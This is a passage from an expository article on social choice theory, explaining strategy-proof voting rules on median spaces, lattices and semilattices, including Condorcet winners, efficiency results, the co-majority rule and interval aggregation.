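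Moulin's theorem extends to trees. Elkind and colleagues report that Danilov described every strategy-proof rule on a tree as a median, suitably defined, of the voters' peaks and phantom peaks.

### Grids, lattices and cities with lakes

In *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several dimensions. On a grid, their condition requires a voter to prefer y to z whenever y is in the rectangle spanned by the voter's peak and z. For example, a council member whose peak is (2, 3) for taxes and spending must rank (4, 5) above (5, 7), but may rank (2, 9) above or below (3, 3).

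The median of three grid points takes the middle value of each coordinate. For peaks (2, 7), (5, 3) and (9, 4), the median is (5, 4), which is nobody's peak. All critical families on a grid are pairs such as "tax of 5 or more" and "tax of 3 or less", so no constraint links the two coordinates. The strategy-proof rules under which every alternative can win therefore apply one of Moulin's rules to each coordinate. The council may use different fixed ballots for taxes and spending. More generally, a product of several spaces is a median space exactly when each of them is.

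Trees and grids are less robust than lines to the removal of an alternative. If the centre of the star above is removed, the remaining alternatives form a Condorcet cycle. Elkind and colleagues observe that removing an alternative can also make preferences in two dimensions stop being single-peaked. On the square, for example, 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 11 is single-peaked. Without 00, the peak is 10, and the voter ranks 11 below 01 even though 11 lies between 10 and 01.

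Whether a set of feasible packages is a median space depends on how the constraints link the decisions. Suppose the members of the European Union choose which issues to decide by majority vote, and can include defence only if they also include foreign policy. This rules out only the pair "defence by majority" and "foreign policy not by majority". If all the constraints are implications of this kind, with one premise and one conclusion, the feasible packages form a *distributive lattice*, a type of median space in which joins and meets give the median. In the court example, however, liability follows from two premises together, which creates a critical family of three.

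Majority voting works if the club may admit *at most* one of three candidates, but not if it must admit *at least* one. In the first case, the critical families are the pairs "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C", and the four possible outcomes form a star with "nobody" at the centre.

Other median spaces are neither products nor lattices. In *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules*, Nehring and Puppe consider a city whose streets form a grid, except where a lake covers some of the crossings. People measure distance along the remaining streets. The remaining crossings form a median space if they are still connected and the lake leaves no hole in the street network.

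In a city with nine crossings in three rows of three, the position of a lake can determine whether majority voting can choose the site of a fire station. If the lake covers the middle crossing of one side, the other eight form a median space, and majority voting works. If it covers the central crossing, the other eight form a cycle, which leaves only dictatorships, as the 6-cycle does.

### Majority voting on pairs of alternatives

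In every median space, shortest paths in a graph can represent betweenness. Neighbours in this graph differ in exactly one property. Majority voting on properties picks the alternative with the smallest total distance to the voters' peaks, but this alternative may lose a majority vote against another.

Buechel (2013), in *Condorcet winners on median spaces*, gives an example with four alternatives, which we can read as decisions on a pool and a library. The three voters have these rankings:

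- Voter 1: 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 11
- Voter 2: 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01
- Voter 3: 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 10

A majority opposes the pool and a majority opposes the library, so the median is 00. But voters 2 and 3 both prefer 11 to 00, so 11 beats 00. Since 11 loses to 10, and both 10 and 01 lose to 00, there is no Condorcet winner.

Buechel proves that in a median space with an odd number of voters, the median is the only possible Condorcet winner. Any other alternative x has a neighbour y on a shortest path to the median. Because y differs from x in a single property, which y shares with the median, a majority of voters have peaks with this property. For each of these voters, y lies between the peak and x, because y has every property that the peak and x share. These voters all prefer y to x, so x loses to y. So if two candidates compete for votes by choosing positions in a median space, and neither can gain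 by moving, both must be at the median.

Buechel also shows that trees are the only graphs on which single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner. Black's guarantee of a Condorcet winner on the line therefore depends on the line being a tree, while Moulin's strategy-proof median rule depends only on the line having medians.

### Convex and separable preferences

In a median space, we can describe single-peaked preferences without mentioning betweenness in general. Nehring and Puppe show that a strict preference is single-peaked there exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

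- It is *convex*: if y is on the only shortest path from x to z, and the voter prefers x to y, then the voter also prefers y to z.
- It is *separable*: if gaining a property is an improvement when moving between one pair of neighbours, it is an improvement between every pair of neighbours that differ in the same property.

This kind of convexity is weaker than unimodality because it applies only to unique shortest paths.

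On a tree, any two points have only one shortest path between them, and every pair of neighbours differs in a property that separates no other pair of neighbours. Separability therefore imposes no restriction, and single-peaked means convex. On the cube, two corners that are not neighbours always have several shortest paths between them, so convexity imposes no restriction and single-peaked means separable.

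On a grid, we need both convexity and separability to show that y is better than z whenever y lies between the peak and z. Suppose a council member's peak is a tax of 3 and spending of 5. Raising the tax to 4 makes the outcome worse because it moves away from the peak. By convexity, each further increase to 5, 6 or 7 makes the outcome worse again if spending stays at 5. By separability, the same tax increases make the outcome worse at every other level of spending. The same argument applies to tax cuts and changes in spending. If y lies between the peak and z, we can therefore move from y to z by changing one coordinate at a time, always away from the peak, and each step makes the outcome worse.

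Separability is the more restrictive assumption for such a council. A member who wants higher taxes only if spending is high violates it, even if their preferences are convex along every row and column of the grid.

On a 6-cycle with points numbered 1 to 6 in order, single-peaked preferences are not convex. A voter with peak 1 ranks the opposite point, 4, below both 3 and 5, even though 4 is on the only shortest path from 3 to 5.

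Economists often assume that a voter's utility is a sum of concave terms, one for each coordinate, so that each further step towards the peak adds no more utility than the last. Nehring and Puppe show that these preferences still form a rich domain on a grid. Restricting voters to them therefore makes no additional rule strategy-proof among the rules that let every alternative win.

### An outcome that every voter dislikes

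The main drawback of voting on properties is inefficiency. Suppose three residents vote on the pool, the library and the park, and their peaks are 110, 101 and 011. Each proposal gets two votes, so the town builds all three.

Now suppose that each resident cares most about stopping the project they oppose, giving a weight of 3 to the right decision on that project and 1 to the right decision on each of the others. Building everything is then worth 1 + 1 = 2 to every resident, and building nothing is worth 3, so all three prefer 000 to the outcome. None of them can gain by misreporting alone, but they could all gain by misreporting together.

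A voter with peak 110 may rank 000 above or below 111, and the ballots don't show which, because the rule uses only the peaks. Nehring and Puppe show that a strategy-proof rule that lets every alternative win always chooses from the convex hull of the peaks. As a result, nobody who knows only the peaks can be sure that some other alternative would be better for everyone.

With three voters on the cube, such outcomes are rare if all single-peaked rankings are equally likely. The peaks must be the three neighbours of one corner, which happens with probability 3/32. Each voter must also rank the opposite corner above the outcome, and only 4 of the 48 single-peaked rankings with a given peak do this. The probability is therefore 3/32 × (1/12)³, or 1 in 18,432.

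Real voters' preferences are not random in this way, but inefficiency need not disappear in large elections. An outcome is efficient if it is some voter's favourite, but Nehring and Puppe point out that when there are many issues, even a large electorate may not include such a voter. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided 28 propositions, which allow more than 268 million combinations of answers. None of the roughly 1.8 million voters had voted for the combination that won.

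### Which strategy-proof rules are efficient

Nehring and Puppe's characterization uses the dimension of a space, which is the largest number of issues whose properties are all independent of each other. Two properties are *independent* if an alternative can have both, neither, or either one without the other. The cube has dimension 3, and a grid has one dimension for each coordinate with at least two levels. Median spaces of dimension 1 are trees, and those of dimension 2 or less are the ones that fit into a product of two trees.

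A rule is *weakly neutral* if the same coalitions win for any two independent properties. It is *almost dictatorial* if one voter alone can decide some issue either way and can secure at least one of the two answers on every other issue. An example is the rule under which voter 1 needs other voters' support only to elect the Republican.

On a rich single-peaked domain, a strategy-proof rule is efficient if and only if:

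1. it is weakly neutral voting by issues, and
2. it is almost dictatorial, or the space is a median space of dimension 1 or 2.

To see why weak neutrality is necessary, suppose that five residents vote on a pool, which needs two votes, and a library, which needs three. Two residents want both and three want neither, so the town builds only the pool. If the first two care more about the library and the other three object more to the pool, all five would prefer building only the library. If the pool and library needed the same number of votes, the town could not build only the pool when everyone prefers building only the library.

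On a grid with two coordinates, weak neutrality is enough to ensure that any change from the outcome makes some voter worse off. Suppose the outcome is a tax of 5 and spending of 4, and someone proposes lower taxes and higher spending. The properties "tax of 5 or more" and "spending of 4 or less" both won. Since the same coalitions win for all properties, any two winning coalitions share a member. So some voter's peak has a tax of at least 5 and spending of at most 4. The outcome lies between this peak and the proposal, so the voter prefers the outcome. The same argument works for changes in any other direction.

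With three dimensions, the argument would need a voter who belongs to three winning coalitions. On the cube, residents 1 and 2 support the pool, residents 1 and 3 support the library, and residents 2 and 3 support the park. Any two of these coalitions overlap, but no resident belongs to all three.

For anonymous rules with at least two voters, the result leaves the following possibilities:

| Space | Efficient strategy-proof rules that are anonymous |
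|---|---|
| Line or tree | all anonymous strategy-proof rules that let every alternative win |
| Grid with two coordinates, or any other product of two trees | only majority voting on properties, with an odd number of voters |
| Median space of dimension 3 or more | none |
| Any space that is not a median space | none |

A council that chooses only a tax level can bias the outcome with fixed ballots and remain efficient. If it also chooses a spending level, it must use the plain median for both to be efficient.

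Border and Jordan had earlier claimed that, for a class of preferences with separable quadratic utility, only dictatorships are both efficient and strategy-proof in two or more dimensions. Nehring and Puppe found that the published proof for two dimensions is valid only for two voters, for whom every neutral rule is dictatorial. With an odd number of voters, three or more, majority voting on each coordinate is a counterexample.

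If a town divides its budget among roads, schools and parks, and every unit spent on roads is worth the same to a given voter, the possible budgets form a two-dimensional median space and efficient voting rules exist. If the town adds a fourth service whose extra units are worth less and less, the budgets no longer form a median space, and only almost dictatorial rules can be efficient.

The court's only anonymous strategy-proof rule, which accepts a proposition only if all judges do, is inefficient too. Suppose some judges think the contract was valid but not broken, and the others think it was broken but not valid. The court then rejects all three propositions. But each judge may care most about the one proposition they accept, and prefer that the court accept all three.

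Nehring and Puppe show that even in median spaces with three or more dimensions, no alternative that differs from the majority outcome in at most two dimensions can be better for everyone. They also show that, among strategy-proof rules, exactly the weakly neutral ones have this property. The three residents can all gain only by reversing all three decisions, because changing one or two would always make someone worse off.

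## Meets, joins and medians in lattices

In some median spaces, we can use an order on the alternatives to find a median with a short calculation. A *partial order* places some alternatives below others but may leave some pairs unordered. It is separate from anyone's preferences. On the cube, where a town decides on a pool, a library and a park, one decision is below another if the second includes every project in the first and at least one more. Thus 100 is below 110, but 100 and 010 are unordered.

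The *join* of x and y, written x ∨ y, is the least element above both, and the *meet*, x ∧ y, is the greatest element below both. ("Above" and "below" here include the element itself.) A partial order is a *lattice* if every pair has a join and a meet. On a line, the join of two numbers is the larger one and the meet is the smaller one. On the cube, 110 ∨ 011 = 111 and 110 ∧ 011 = 010.

In a lattice, z lies between x and y when x ∧ y ≤ z ≤ x ∨ y. This agrees with the earlier definitions on lines, cubes and grids. On a grid, for example, the meet and the join are the lower-left and upper-right corners of the rectangle spanned by x and y.

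The formula for the median is

m(x, y, z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ z) ∨ (x ∧ z).

For the numbers 2, 5 and 9, the three pairwise meets are 2, 5 and 2, and their join is 5. On the cube, the formula gives the majority's answer on each digit, as before.

### Distributive lattices and the diamond

Swapping meets and joins gives the *dual* formula,

(x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z).

In any lattice, the first formula gives an element at or below the one from the dual, because each of the three meets is at or below each of the three joins. The two are equal if the lattice is *distributive*, meaning that x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) for all x, y and z. This law implies the same law with meets and joins swapped, so (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z) in the dual equals x ∨ (y ∧ z). Taking the meet with y ∨ z then gives (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ z), which is the first formula.

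The smallest non-distributive lattices have five elements. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, must decide which of them will merge. They can all stay separate, all merge, or form one of the pairs AB, AC and BC. One outcome is below another if all towns merged with each other in the first are also merged with each other in the second. These five outcomes form a non-distributive lattice called the *diamond*.

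Any two of the pairs AB, AC and BC have the meet "all separate". Their join is "all merged", because merging A with both B and C puts all three towns together. If three voters want AB, AC and BC respectively, the median formula gives "all separate" and its dual gives "all merged". The distributive law fails because AB ∧ (AC ∨ BC) is AB, while (AB ∧ AC) ∨ (AB ∧ BC) is "all separate".

Betweenness also violates antisymmetry (T4) here, because all five outcomes lie between AB and AC, and all five lie between AB and BC. A voter with peak AB and single-peaked preferences would therefore have to rank BC above AC and AC above BC. Distributive lattices always satisfy T4. If y lies between x and z, then m(x, y, z) = y. If z also lies between x and y, the same median equals z, so y = z.

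### Strategy-proof rules as iterated medians

Savaglio and Vannucci describe the strategy-proof rules on every *bounded* distributive lattice, one with a least element 0 and a greatest element 1. The lattice can be infinite. Their examples include lists of grades that a jury gives to several wines, definitions of poverty based on several kinds of deprivation, and portfolios of stock options.

A tops-only rule is strategy-proof exactly when one can compute it by taking medians of votes and constants, then medians of the results, and so on. This holds both when voters may have any single-peaked preferences and when they may have any unimodal ones.

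1. As under voting by issues, the outcome of an honest vote must lie between the voter's peak p and any outcome y that the voter could get by lying. If it does not, consider a voter who ranks p first, everything else between p and y second, and all other alternatives last. This preference is unimodal, and the voter gains by lying. A similar preference works for the single-peaked case.
2. Now fix every ballot except voter 1's. Let a be the outcome if voter 1 votes for 0, b the outcome if voter 1 votes for 1, and f(x) the outcome if voter 1 votes for x. By step 1, a lies between 0 and f(x), so a ≤ f(x), and similarly f(x) ≤ b. Also, f(x) lies between x and a and between x and b. Together, these facts give a ∨ (x ∧ b) ≤ f(x) ≤ b ∧ (x ∨ a). In a distributive lattice, both ends equal m(a, x, b), so f(x) = m(a, x, b).
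3. The outcomes a and b depend on the other voters' ballots, and the same argument applies to voter 2, then voter 3, and so on. In the end, only constants remain. These are the outcomes at the 2ⁿ profiles in which everyone votes for 0 or 1.

With two voters, the result is

f(x₁, x₂) = m( m(f(0,0), x₂, f(0,1)), x₁, m(f(1,0), x₂, f(1,1)) ).

Suppose two residents decide on a pool, which needs both votes, and a library, which needs one. The four constants are then 00, 01, 01 and 11. If resident 1 votes for 10 and resident 2 for 11, the inner medians are m(00, 11, 01) = 01 and m(01, 11, 11) = 11. The outcome is m(01, 10, 11) = 11, so the town builds both.

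Conversely, every iterated median is strategy-proof. Constant rules and dictatorships satisfy the betweenness condition in step 1. The median of three rules that satisfy it does too, because the distributive law gives p ∧ m(u, v, w) = m(p ∧ u, p ∧ v, p ∧ w) and the same equation with joins.

On finite lattices, these rules overlap with voting by issues. Savaglio and Vannucci also cover rules under which some alternatives can never win, but they assume the tops-only property, which Nehring and Puppe derive. Unless the lattice is a line, groups of voters may still be able to gain by lying together.

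The theorem also needs a large domain. In an example from Savaglio and Vannucci, which we can place on a scale from 1 to 4, two voters can have only the preferences 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ~ 4 and 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ~ 4. If both report the same peak, that peak wins. If voter 1 reports 1 and voter 2 reports 3, the outcome is 2, and if they swap reports, it is 4. Neither voter can gain by lying, but the rule is not an iterated median, because 4 does not lie between 3 and 1.

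### Moulin's min–max formula

On a line, meets are minima and joins are maxima, so an iterated median becomes a formula with minima and maxima. Weymark gives Moulin's version for rules that need not be anonymous:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = min over all S of max{a_S, and xᵢ for every i in S}.

Here S ranges over all sets of voters, including the empty set. If the line has a lowest and a highest alternative, the constant a_S is the outcome when the members of S vote for the lowest and everyone else votes for the highest.

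Savaglio and Vannucci's general formula swaps meet and join. For each set S of voters, it takes the meet of a constant and the votes in S, and then it takes the join of these meets over all S. The constant for S is now the outcome when the members of S vote for 1 and everyone else votes for 0. On a line, the formula is a maximum of minima.

Take two voters on the scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the outcome is 7 if only voter 1 votes for 10 and the other votes for 0, and 4 if only voter 2 votes for 10. If both vote for the same end, that end wins. For peaks 9 and 5, the two formulas give the same outcome:

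- min{10, max(9, 4), max(5, 7), max(9, 5, 0)} = min{10, 9, 7, 9} = 7
- max{0, min(9, 7), min(5, 4), min(9, 5, 10)} = max{0, 7, 4, 5} = 7

If the rule is anonymous, the constants depend only on the size of S. For the committee with peaks 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 and fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, we compare the highest peak with 2, the second highest with 4, and so on, ending with the lowest peak and 10. The smaller numbers in the five pairs are 2, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest of these is 4, which is also the median of the five peaks and four fixed ballots. Moulin proved his theorems about anonymous and general rules separately. Weymark derives the anonymous theorem from the general one by showing when a median equals such a combination of minima and maxima.

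Similar formulas existed before anyone used them to study manipulation on general lattices. Savaglio and Vannucci credit Bernard Monjardet, who in 1990 studied rules that take the meet of the proposals in each winning coalition and then the join of the results. Monjardet was looking for reasonable ways to combine proposals and did not consider whether people would propose honestly. Majority rule is one of the rules he studied, and the theorem on iterated medians implies that it is strategy-proof on every bounded distributive lattice if the number of voters is odd.

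### Median semilattices and rankings with ties

Some median spaces have joins for all pairs but meets for only some. A partial order in which every pair has a join is a *join-semilattice*. A finite one is a *median semilattice* if it meets two conditions:

1. The elements above any given element form a distributive lattice.
2. If each pair among three elements has a meet, all three have a common meet.

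The dual formula then always gives a median. The joins x ∨ y and y ∨ z are both above y, so they have a meet by condition 1. The other two pairs of joins have meets for the same reason, so all three joins have a meet by condition 2.

The club that must admit at least one of three candidates satisfies condition 1 but not condition 2. If we order the outcomes by inclusion, any two of the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} have a meet, because they share a candidate. But the three sets together have no meet, because no candidate is in all of them.

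Savaglio and Vannucci (2022), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation*, use this structure to combine rankings with ties. We write ties in brackets, so a[bc] ranks a first, with b and c tied below it. A *cut* divides the alternatives into an upper and a lower group, and a ranking has this cut if it puts everything in the upper group strictly above everything in the lower group. The ranking abc has two cuts, one below a and one below b, while a[bc] has only the first.

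One ranking is above another in the semilattice if its cuts are a proper subset of the other's, so a complete tie is at the top. The join of two rankings has only the cuts they share. Their meet, if it exists, has all the cuts of both. The rankings [ab]c and a[bc] have the meet abc, but abc and acb have no meet.

Both conditions hold. The rankings above a given ranking result from removing any of its cuts, so they form a lattice like the cube. A set of cuts forms a ranking if, for every two cuts, one upper group contains the other. Since this condition involves only pairs of cuts, three rankings have a common meet whenever each pair does.

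For each majority of voters, Savaglio and Vannucci's *co-majority rule* takes the join of their rankings, and then it takes the meet of all these joins. The group ranking therefore has a cut exactly when a majority of voters' rankings have it. Any two such cuts can belong to the same ranking, because any two majorities share a voter, whose ranking has both cuts. Nehring and Puppe's proposal to vote on lower contour sets gives the same result.

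Savaglio and Vannucci prove that, when the number of voters is odd, the co-majority rule is the only anonymous, strategy-proof rule that always picks one of two rankings when every voter proposes one of those two. Strategy-proofness here concerns voters' preferences over whole group rankings, and these preferences must be single-peaked with respect to the betweenness that the median defines.

This assumption is restrictive. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab. No cut has a majority, so all three alternatives tie. If voter 1 reports bac instead, a majority has the cut below b, and the outcome is b[ac]. Voter 1 gains from this lie if they prefer b in first place to a three-way tie. Single-peakedness rules out this preference because the complete tie lies between abc and b[ac], but a voter who cares mainly about which alternative comes first could easily have it.

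### The Condorcet–Kemeny rule and Arrow's conditions

The *Condorcet–Kemeny rule* picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. Savaglio and Vannucci show that a generalized version of this rule gives the same ranking as the co-majority rule when the number of voters is odd. In their version, the distance between two rankings is the smallest number of steps needed to turn one into the other, where each step merges two neighbouring levels or splits a level in two. This equals the number of cuts that only one of the two rankings has. To minimize the total distance, the group ranking must therefore have exactly the cuts that a majority of the voters' rankings have.

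The usual Kemeny distance instead counts disagreements about pairs of alternatives, and the resulting rule is different. The following three voters show why.

| Voter | Ranking | Upper groups of its cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcd | {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, c} |
| 2 | cabd | {c}, {a, c}, {a, b, c} |
| 3 | dabc | {d}, {a, d}, {a, b, d} |

Only the cut between {a, b, c} and d has a majority, so the co-majority rule gives [abc]d. Yet for every pair of alternatives, a majority agrees with the ranking abcd. That ranking therefore has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, and the usual Kemeny rule picks it. Savaglio and Vannucci show that a Condorcet winner is always in the top level under the co-majority rule, but it may share that level, as a does here with b and c.

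Arrow's theorem shows that no non-dictatorial rule can turn every profile of rankings into a group ranking and satisfy both *independence of irrelevant alternatives* and the *weak Pareto condition*. Independence requires the group's comparison of a and b to depend only on how each voter compares them. The weak Pareto condition requires the group to rank a strictly above b whenever every voter does.

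Savaglio and Vannucci drop the independence condition. With the rankings abc, bca and cab, all three alternatives tie. If voter 3 switches from cab to acb, the cut below a gains a majority and the outcome becomes a[bc]. The group now ranks a above b, although no voter's comparison of a and b has changed. The co-majority rule satisfies a weaker condition, under which whether the group ranking has a cut depends only on which voters' rankings have it.

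The rule also violates the weak Pareto condition. In the table, all three voters rank a above b, but the group ranks them equally. Vannucci (2022) calls such a result a stalemate in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*. The rule does satisfy a weaker condition. If every voter ranks a at least as high as b, so does the group.

Arrow defended independence as protection against people who manipulate the *agenda*, the list of alternatives to be ranked. In the table, if the group removes d and votes again, the rankings become abc, cab and abc, and the co-majority outcome is abc. Including d made a, b and c tie, even though d came last.

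Vannucci argues that this is a problem only if voters submit their rankings after the group has chosen the agenda. If they rank all admissible alternatives at the same time as they propose agendas, the group can compute one overall ranking and then remove the alternatives that are not on the agenda. The order of a, b and c is the same whether or not d is on the agenda. This prevents agenda manipulation without requiring independence, but voters must rank alternatives that the group may never consider.

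Another option is to keep independence and give up transitivity. Savaglio and Vannucci show that majority voting on each pair is strategy-proof if the outcome can be any set of pairwise comparisons, because these sets form a distributive lattice. But the outcome may then contain a Condorcet cycle.

### Choosing an interval of numbers

Groups sometimes have to choose a range, such as the start and end of a meeting or the ages that a school curriculum covers. We can write a range as [a, b], with a ≤ b, and put [a, b] below [c, d] when a ≤ c and b ≤ d. Their meet has the smaller left endpoint and the smaller right endpoint, and their join has the larger ones. Both are valid ranges because a ≤ b and c ≤ d imply that min(a, c) ≤ min(b, d) and max(a, c) ≤ max(b, d). The lattice is distributive because minima and maxima obey the distributive law at each endpoint.

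If three people want a meeting to run from 9 to 12, 10 to 20 and 14 to 17 respectively, the median meeting starts at 10 and ends at 17. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu 2026) treats an interval's two endpoints as coordinates and defines single-peaked preferences as on a grid. Under this definition, someone whose ideal is 10 to 17 must prefer 12 to 18 over 14 to 20.

This assumption suits people who care about each endpoint separately, but not those who care about the length of the meeting. A person whose ideal meeting runs from 9 to 12 must prefer one from 10 to 12 over one from 10 to 13, even if they need three hours.

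Yu proves that the tops-only, strategy-proof rules are the *Left-Right rules*, which apply the min–max formula to each endpoint and use a range as the constant for each set of voters. Since the ranges within fixed limits form a bounded distributive lattice, this is a special case of the theorem on iterated medians. If the rule is also anonymous, it takes the median of the n votes and n+1 fixed ranges, separately for each endpoint.

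Because the constants must be ranges, the group cannot combine just any two of Moulin's rules. Picking the latest proposed start and picking the earliest proposed end are each strategy-proof, but together they would turn proposals of 9 to 12 and 14 to 17 into a meeting that starts at 14 and ends at 12. The earliest start and the latest end always give a valid range.

Yu's efficiency result goes beyond the theorem on iterated medians. With an odd number of voters, the plain median is the only anonymous, strategy-proof and efficient rule, and with an even number no such rule exists. Yu credits Block with showing in 2010 that the median is efficient when the endpoints come from a finite list. Yu allows the endpoints to be any real numbers within fixed limits and proves that no other rule meets all three conditions. The result does not need the tops-only assumption if preferences are continuous.

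With two voters, both may prefer another outcome to the one the rule picks. Suppose the rule picks the earlier start and the earlier end. If one person wants 9 to 17 and the other wants 12 to 14, the outcome is 9 to 14. But if the first person cares more about the end and the second cares more about the start, both would prefer 12 to 17. Picking the later start and the later end gives 12 to 17, but both would prefer 9 to 14 if the first person cares more about the start and the second cares more about the end.

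## Recovering an order on the alternatives from the voting rule

So far we have started with a structure on the alternatives, such as a line, a list of properties or a lattice, and asked which rules are strategy-proof. We can also start with a strategy-proof rule and ask what structure it implies. Salvador Barberà attributes to Faruk Gul the conjecture that well-behaved strategy-proof rules always involve some form of single-peaked preferences and some version of the median rule.

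In *On Strategy-Proofness and the Salience of Single-Peakedness*, Chatterji and Massó (2018) prove a result of this kind without assuming any structure on the alternatives. The set of alternatives may be infinite, and voters may be indifferent between some of them, but each voter must have a single peak.

### An order from a two-voter rule

Let f be a tops-only rule for two voters, and let f(x, y) be the outcome when their peaks are x and y. We write x ≽ y, and say that x is above y, when f(x, y) = x. Anna Bogomolnaia introduced this construction in her 1998 dissertation.

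If f is unanimous, then f(x, x) = x, so every alternative is above itself. If f is anonymous, then f(x, y) = f(y, x), so two different alternatives cannot each be above the other.

Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and f picks the median of the two peaks and a fixed ballot at 0.5. Then f(0.2, 0.4) = 0.4, so 0.4 is above 0.2. But f(0.2, 0.8) = 0.5, so neither 0.2 nor 0.8 is above the other, and 0.5 is above both. The order rises from 0 and from 1 to its top element, 0.5, and f(x, y) is always the join of x and y.

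To prove that f is a join in general, Chatterji and Massó need a rich domain. This means that whenever y is above x in the order, and a third alternative z is not both above x and below y, the domain contains a preference with peak x that ranks y ahead of z, and one with peak y that ranks x ahead of z.

If f is strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous on such a domain, the proof takes three steps.

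1. *The outcome is above both peaks.* Suppose f(x, y) = z. If voter 2's peak were z, reporting y would produce z, so an honest report must produce z too. Hence f(x, z) = z, and by the same argument f(z, y) = z.
2. *The relation is transitive.* Suppose x is above y and y is above z, but f(x, z) is some w other than x. By step 1, w is above x. It cannot be y, because x is above y. Since x is not above w, the domain contains a preference with peak x that ranks y above w. If the other voter reports z, a voter with this preference gets w by being honest and y by reporting y, which contradicts strategy-proofness.
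3. *The outcome is the lowest alternative above both peaks.* Let z = f(x, y), and let v be any alternative above both x and y. If v were not above z, the domain would contain a preference with peak x that ranks v above z. If the other voter reports y, a voter with this preference gets z by being honest and v by reporting v, again a contradiction.

The alternatives therefore form a semilattice, and f picks the join of the two peaks.

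We can split any larger even number of voters into two equal blocks and let each block vote as one person. The resulting two-voter rule is still strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous. However, different rules can reduce to the same two-voter rule and so produce the same order. With four voters on the line, the fixed ballots 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same order as three fixed ballots at 0.5, because only the middle fixed ballot matters when two voters report x and two report y.

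When there are finitely many alternatives, we can also describe the two-voter rule as voting on properties. Each alternative a defines the property of being "a or below". The join of two peaks has this property exactly when both peaks have it, so each property requires both votes to pass.

### Semilattice single-peaked preferences

We can now work out which preferences the domain may contain. If a voter's peak is x and the other voter reports y, honesty leads to x ∨ y, and reporting z leads to z ∨ y. A preference with peak x is *semilattice single-peaked* if, for all y and z,

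x ∨ y is at least as good as z ∨ y.

Chatterji and Massó consider a strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous rule for an even number of voters. Their main theorem is that if the domain is rich for the order the rule generates, then every preference in the domain is semilattice single-peaked for that order.

They also give an equivalent definition in two parts:

1. If y is above the peak x, and z is above y, then y is at least as good as z.
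2. If w is not above x, then x ∨ w is at least as good as w.

Part 1 follows from the first definition because x ∨ y = y and z ∨ y = z. For part 2, we let y = z = w. For the converse, let s = z ∨ y. By part 2, x ∨ s is at least as good as s (they are equal if s is above x). Since s is above y, x ∨ s is above x ∨ y. Part 1 then implies that x ∨ y is at least as good as x ∨ s, and therefore at least as good as s.

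The definition restricts preferences only in the upward direction of the order. If the fixed ballot is at 0.5 and a voter's peak is at 0.2, the voter's satisfaction cannot rise between 0.2 and 0.5, and nothing to the right of 0.5 can be better than 0.5. The voter's preferences are otherwise unrestricted, so the alternatives to the left of 0.2 can be ranked in any way below the peak, and those to the right of 0.5 in any order among themselves. For example, the voter may prefer 0 to both 0.1 and 0.3, and 1 to 0.6. Ordinary single-peakedness rules out preferring 0 to 0.1 or 1 to 0.6.

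The voter's options explain why these comparisons are free:

| Other voter's report | Outcomes the voter can bring about | Outcome of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the first row, an honest vote leads to the voter's peak. In the last row, it leads to 0.5, which is at least as good as the 0.6 or 0.8 the voter could otherwise obtain, so it does not matter which of those two is better.

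The same happens with yes-or-no decisions. In the earlier example with two residents, where the pool needs both votes and the library needs one, the top of the order is 01, the library alone. A resident who wants both may rank 10 (the pool alone) and 00 (neither) in either order, because an honest vote always secures the library. Single-peakedness on the square would require ranking 10 above 00.

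Chatterji and Massó show that a preference is single-peaked on the line exactly when it is semilattice single-peaked for every position of the fixed ballot. Checking the two end positions is enough. With the fixed ballot at 1, the rule picks the larger peak, and semilattice single-peakedness requires that satisfaction not rise as we move right from the voter's peak. With the fixed ballot at 0, the rule picks the smaller peak, and satisfaction must not rise as we move left.

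Semilattice single-peakedness is also sufficient for a well-behaved rule to exist. On any semilattice, the *supremum rule* picks the join (or supremum) of all the voters' peaks. If s is the join of the other voters' peaks, a voter with peak x gets x ∨ s by reporting x and z ∨ s by reporting z. By the definition of semilattice single-peakedness, the voter likes x ∨ s at least as much as z ∨ s, so the rule is strategy-proof for any number of voters.

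The rule we started from may need a stronger restriction on voters' preferences to be strategy-proof. Suppose there are four voters and fixed ballots at 0, 0.5 and 1. One voter's peak is 0.2, and the others report 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the first voter reports 0.2, the outcome is 0.7, but reporting 1 raises it to 0.8. A voter with semilattice single-peaked preferences may prefer 0.8, so this rule is not strategy-proof on the larger domain of such preferences, but the supremum rule is.

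### Recovering trees

In *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010) proved an earlier theorem that yields a tree, for finitely many alternatives and strict rankings. They link two alternatives if the domain contains two rankings that have these alternatives in the first two places, in opposite orders, and agree on everything else. They call a domain rich if the links connect all the alternatives, directly or through others. If a rich domain has a strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous rule for an even number of voters, the links form a tree.

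When voters may have any ranking, every two alternatives are linked. With three or more alternatives, the links contain cycles, so no such rule exists, in line with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The same conclusion holds for some much smaller domains, because m(m−1) rankings can be enough to link every pair of m alternatives. For five alternatives, that is 20 of the 120 possible rankings.

The theorem also shows that the rankings must be *semi-single-peaked*. This means there is an alternative α such that each ranking meets two conditions on every path that cannot be extended. The *threshold* of such a path is the point on it nearest to α, which is α itself if the path contains it.

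- Between the peak and the threshold, alternatives get worse with distance from the peak.
- Everything beyond the threshold is worse than the threshold.

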